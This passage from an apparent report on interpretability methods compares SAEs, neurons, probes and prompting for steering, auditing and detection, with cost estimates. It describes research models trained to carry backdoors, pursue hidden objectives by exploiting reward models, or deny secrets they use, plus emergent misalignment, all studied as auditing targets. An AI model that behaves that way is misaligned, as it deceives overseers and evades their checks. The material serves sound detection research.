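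The selected neurons can be used to predict wrong answers, but many other neurons would have done nearly as well. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Doubling the nine neurons' activations gave 49.0%, so neither intervention improved the answers.

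### Changing what a model does

For steering, the obvious rival is a sentence in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. A language model gives each steered answer three marks from 0 to 2, for containing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and reading fluently (f), which the benchmark combines as a harmonic mean:

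score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. An answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the user's question therefore scores 0.

One of the simplest steering methods is a difference vector. The researcher averages the activations on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). Another method, ReFT-r1, trains a direction on examples for both detection and steering. These are the average results:

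| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

AxBench took its concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. That latent often detected the concept poorly. Choosing a latent with labelled examples instead usually gave a better detector, which suggests that the descriptions caused much of the problem. Even the better latents only matched a word-counting classifier at detection, with both scoring about 0.91, and they were no better for steering than the original latents.

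A latent that detects a concept well may have little effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore chose latents by their effect on the output instead of the text that activates them. This made SAE steering two to three times as effective, enough to compete with trained methods. SAEs' low score on AxBench is thus partly a result of how the benchmark chose latents.

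Descriptions alone may not be enough to choose which feature to steer with. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presents ten groups of three to five features that look alike. When the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by a negative number, only one feature in each group steered the model on the given prompt. In the group for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", all three features seemed to be about blue. Testing each candidate takes only a few runs of the model, so anyone who steers with features can do this.

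According to Shone and Dunlap, neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. A neuron's output vector already exists in the weights, so a user who has found a suitable neuron doesn't need to train a direction. However, every trained method in AxBench had a lower average score than prompting, so neurons may still steer less well than a prompt.

Directions can also come from a few words or a small set of invented examples. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) ran the J-lens in reverse on Qwen3-1.7B, starting from words for a concept and calculating a direction that should promote them. This worked well for simple behaviours such as answering in capital letters, but was brittle for behaviours that a few words cannot express.

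OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model and made it better at mathematics. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to steering. Astra found that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and built a direction from them. Astra didn't need a feature map because the repetition was visible in the small model's answers.

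Successful steering is also weak evidence that a direction is a feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a direction had one fixed meaning, changing its strength should only make the effect weaker or stronger. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so naturally occurring features may be more consistent, but a test at one strength cannot show that they are.

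Prompting and difference vectors both require the user to know what to change. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that starts when a trigger appears in the prompt. They built a direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used for a probe to detect such models. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model does not know the trigger.

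### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues use this limitation to defend SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). An SAE can suggest candidate concepts without labels, while a probe can only detect a concept someone has already named. The researchers accept the negative results but argue that these concern tasks for which an SAE was never the best tool.

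The argument shows that probes cannot do this task, but not that the task requires a feature map. An investigator can also question the model and read its answers, or ask another model to do both. Researchers can compare these approaches in auditing games, where one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models, the automatic judges that score answers during training, would rate highly, including things users would not want. This hidden objective led to odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Three of the four auditing teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and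 did not find it. This is evidence that deeper access helps, but not that SAEs specifically do, because the successful teams could also search the data that had created the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a more demanding task, in which AI agents investigated an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Without the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. This condition is realistic because outside auditors often can't get the training data.

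If attempts were independent, the NLA agents would have a 72% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.88¹⁰), and the other agents at most 26%. But an auditor would have about seven wrong answers for each right one, and no answer key to show which is right. Separate attempts with the same NLA may also fail for the same reason, for example because its descriptions omit the objective. The NLA is therefore more useful for finding leads than for reaching a verdict, provided that the auditor has another way to check those leads.

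Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, have done better in other tests. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. In most settings, the best way to extract the secret was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue. SAEs and other internal tools also helped, but this method costs almost nothing to run. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, covers a wider range of hidden behaviours. Their investigating agent could benefit from internal tools, but it did best with black-box tools, especially those in which other models wrote varied prompts for the model being investigated.

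These results favour trying black-box tools first, but internal tools are still needed because a black-box test can only succeed if some prompt makes the model reveal the behaviour. Researchers planted the secrets in these models, and a newly trained secret may be easier to elicit than one that a capable model has an incentive to hide, though nobody knows how much easier.

Emergent misalignment shows how the two kinds of tool can work together. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by asking ordinary questions of a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. The model also gave malicious answers on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers then used an SAE to look for the cause. They selected the latents that had become more active after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. The one with the strongest effect, which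 they called the "toxic persona" latent, was associated with morally questionable characters. Amplifying it produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them.

Researchers did not need an SAE just to control the behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) suppressed it with a difference vector in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. The SAE added an explanation, that fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned. In some cases researchers could find a clue to this more easily by reading the written reasoning of OpenAI's misaligned reasoning models, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. The SAE could supply the same clue for models that do not write out their reasoning, and it also gave researchers a quantity to measure and change.

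Anthropic's researchers follow a similar order, according to *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson). They typically start with transcripts that show worrying behaviour, then look for SAE features that are active in them, such as features for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. Because this procedure starts from behaviour that someone noticed, it may miss a danger that has not appeared in any transcript.

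An auditor who has a model from both before and after fine-tuning can also look for what changed without first observing the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The comparison would help less with behaviour that was already in the original model.

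SAEs have a clearer advantage when the aim is to learn about a collection of texts instead of a model. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with texts that have a known outcome, such as restaurant reviews with ratings. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each text into a list of numbers with an embedding model, and train an SAE on these lists.
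2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, which turns it into a hypothesis about the texts.

Dugan and colleagues give two of the resulting hypotheses as examples: news stories that mention surprise or shock get more engagement, and restaurant reviews that mention food safety give lower ratings. Methods that show a language model some of the texts and ask it for hypotheses needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the SAE method. On real datasets, the SAE method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as they did.

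SAEs' failures to recover known features matter less for this use, because researchers can test every hypothesis on texts that the method has not seen. A bad latent usually leads to a hypothesis that fails the test, and a missing latent means that researchers may overlook a hypothesis. The dictionary doesn't have to match what a network uses internally. The hypotheses still describe only correlations, so adding the word "shocking" to a headline might not attract more readers, even if headlines with that word get more.

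### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

The best-known commercial use of SAEs is detecting a known concept, the type of task where research results for SAEs are least favourable. In 2025, the Japanese technology company Rakuten began using SAE probes to find personal data, such as names and addresses, in Japanese and English messages to its AI agents. Privacy rules made it hard to train on real customers' messages, so the developers trained the probes on synthetic ones. SAEs are supposed to handle this kind of difference between training and test data well.

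Goodfire, which built the system with Rakuten and sells interpretability services, reports that probes on a small Llama model detected personal data in messages far better than the same model did when asked directly. It says the probes cost up to 500 times less than using a large commercial model as the judge. Goodfire produced these results itself and chose the methods it compared the probes with.

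Most of this saving comes from using a small model rather than from the SAE. A large judge model needs more compute because it has many more weights and has to process instructions with every message. Any probe on a small model avoids both. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, and the encoder of an SAE with 65,536 latents would add about 0.5 billion, or 3%. A linear probe would add a few thousand. The two kinds of probe therefore need nearly the same total compute, and the SAE is worth having only if it makes fewer errors or if people need to read the reasons for a decision.

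### When a feature map pays for itself

Most of the cost of a feature map comes before anyone uses it, while a probe has a cost for each new concept. A map with a fixed cost F therefore pays for itself only if:

number of questions > F / (cost per question without the map − cost per question with it)

Suppose each question is a request to detect one concept. A probe needs 200 labelled examples at 50 cents each and an hour of a researcher's time at $100, for a total of $200. With a map, the researcher spends half an hour finding a suitable unit and checks it on 100 labelled examples, for a total of $100. The saving is $100 per question. At the description prices in the previous section, and ignoring the cost of training a dictionary or collecting activations, the break-even points are:

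| Map | Fixed cost | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All neuron poles in Llama-3.1-8B, one short description each | $184 | 2 |
| 16 million SAE latents, described and scored | $205,000 | 2,050 |
| All neuron poles in Llama-3.1-8B, described by an agent at $0.41 each | $376,000 | 3,760 |

The saving depends heavily on the price of labels. If a language model supplies them for almost nothing, the probe costs $100 per question and the map $50, so the number of questions needed to break even doubles. The formula also assumes that the probe and the map give equally good answers. If the unit from the map is a worse detector and its extra errors cost $100 per question, the saving disappears and the map never breaks even. Someone who downloads a published dictionary with descriptions avoids almost all of the fixed cost and can ignore the break-even point, but still has to compare the answers'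 quality.

Unknown questions do not fit the formula because they have no cost without the map. Nobody can price a probe for a concept that nobody has named. For these, a buyer has to estimate what a discovery would be worth:

value of the map = chance of a hidden danger × extra chance of finding it × cost of missing it

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and missing it would cost $100 million. If a map raises the chance of finding the objective by nine percentage points, roughly the NLA's lead over other tools in the audit without training data, the map is worth 0.01 × 0.09 × $100 million = $90,000. If the chance of a hidden objective is 0.1%, the map is worth $9,000. Both values are 100 times as high if missing the objective would cost $10 billion.

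Nobody can measure the first or last of these numbers for a new model, so the calculation cannot settle whether to buy the map. It does show that an audit experiment should measure how much the map raises the chance of discovery over the best black-box audit the buyer could run for the same money, counting the time people spend on false leads as part of the price.
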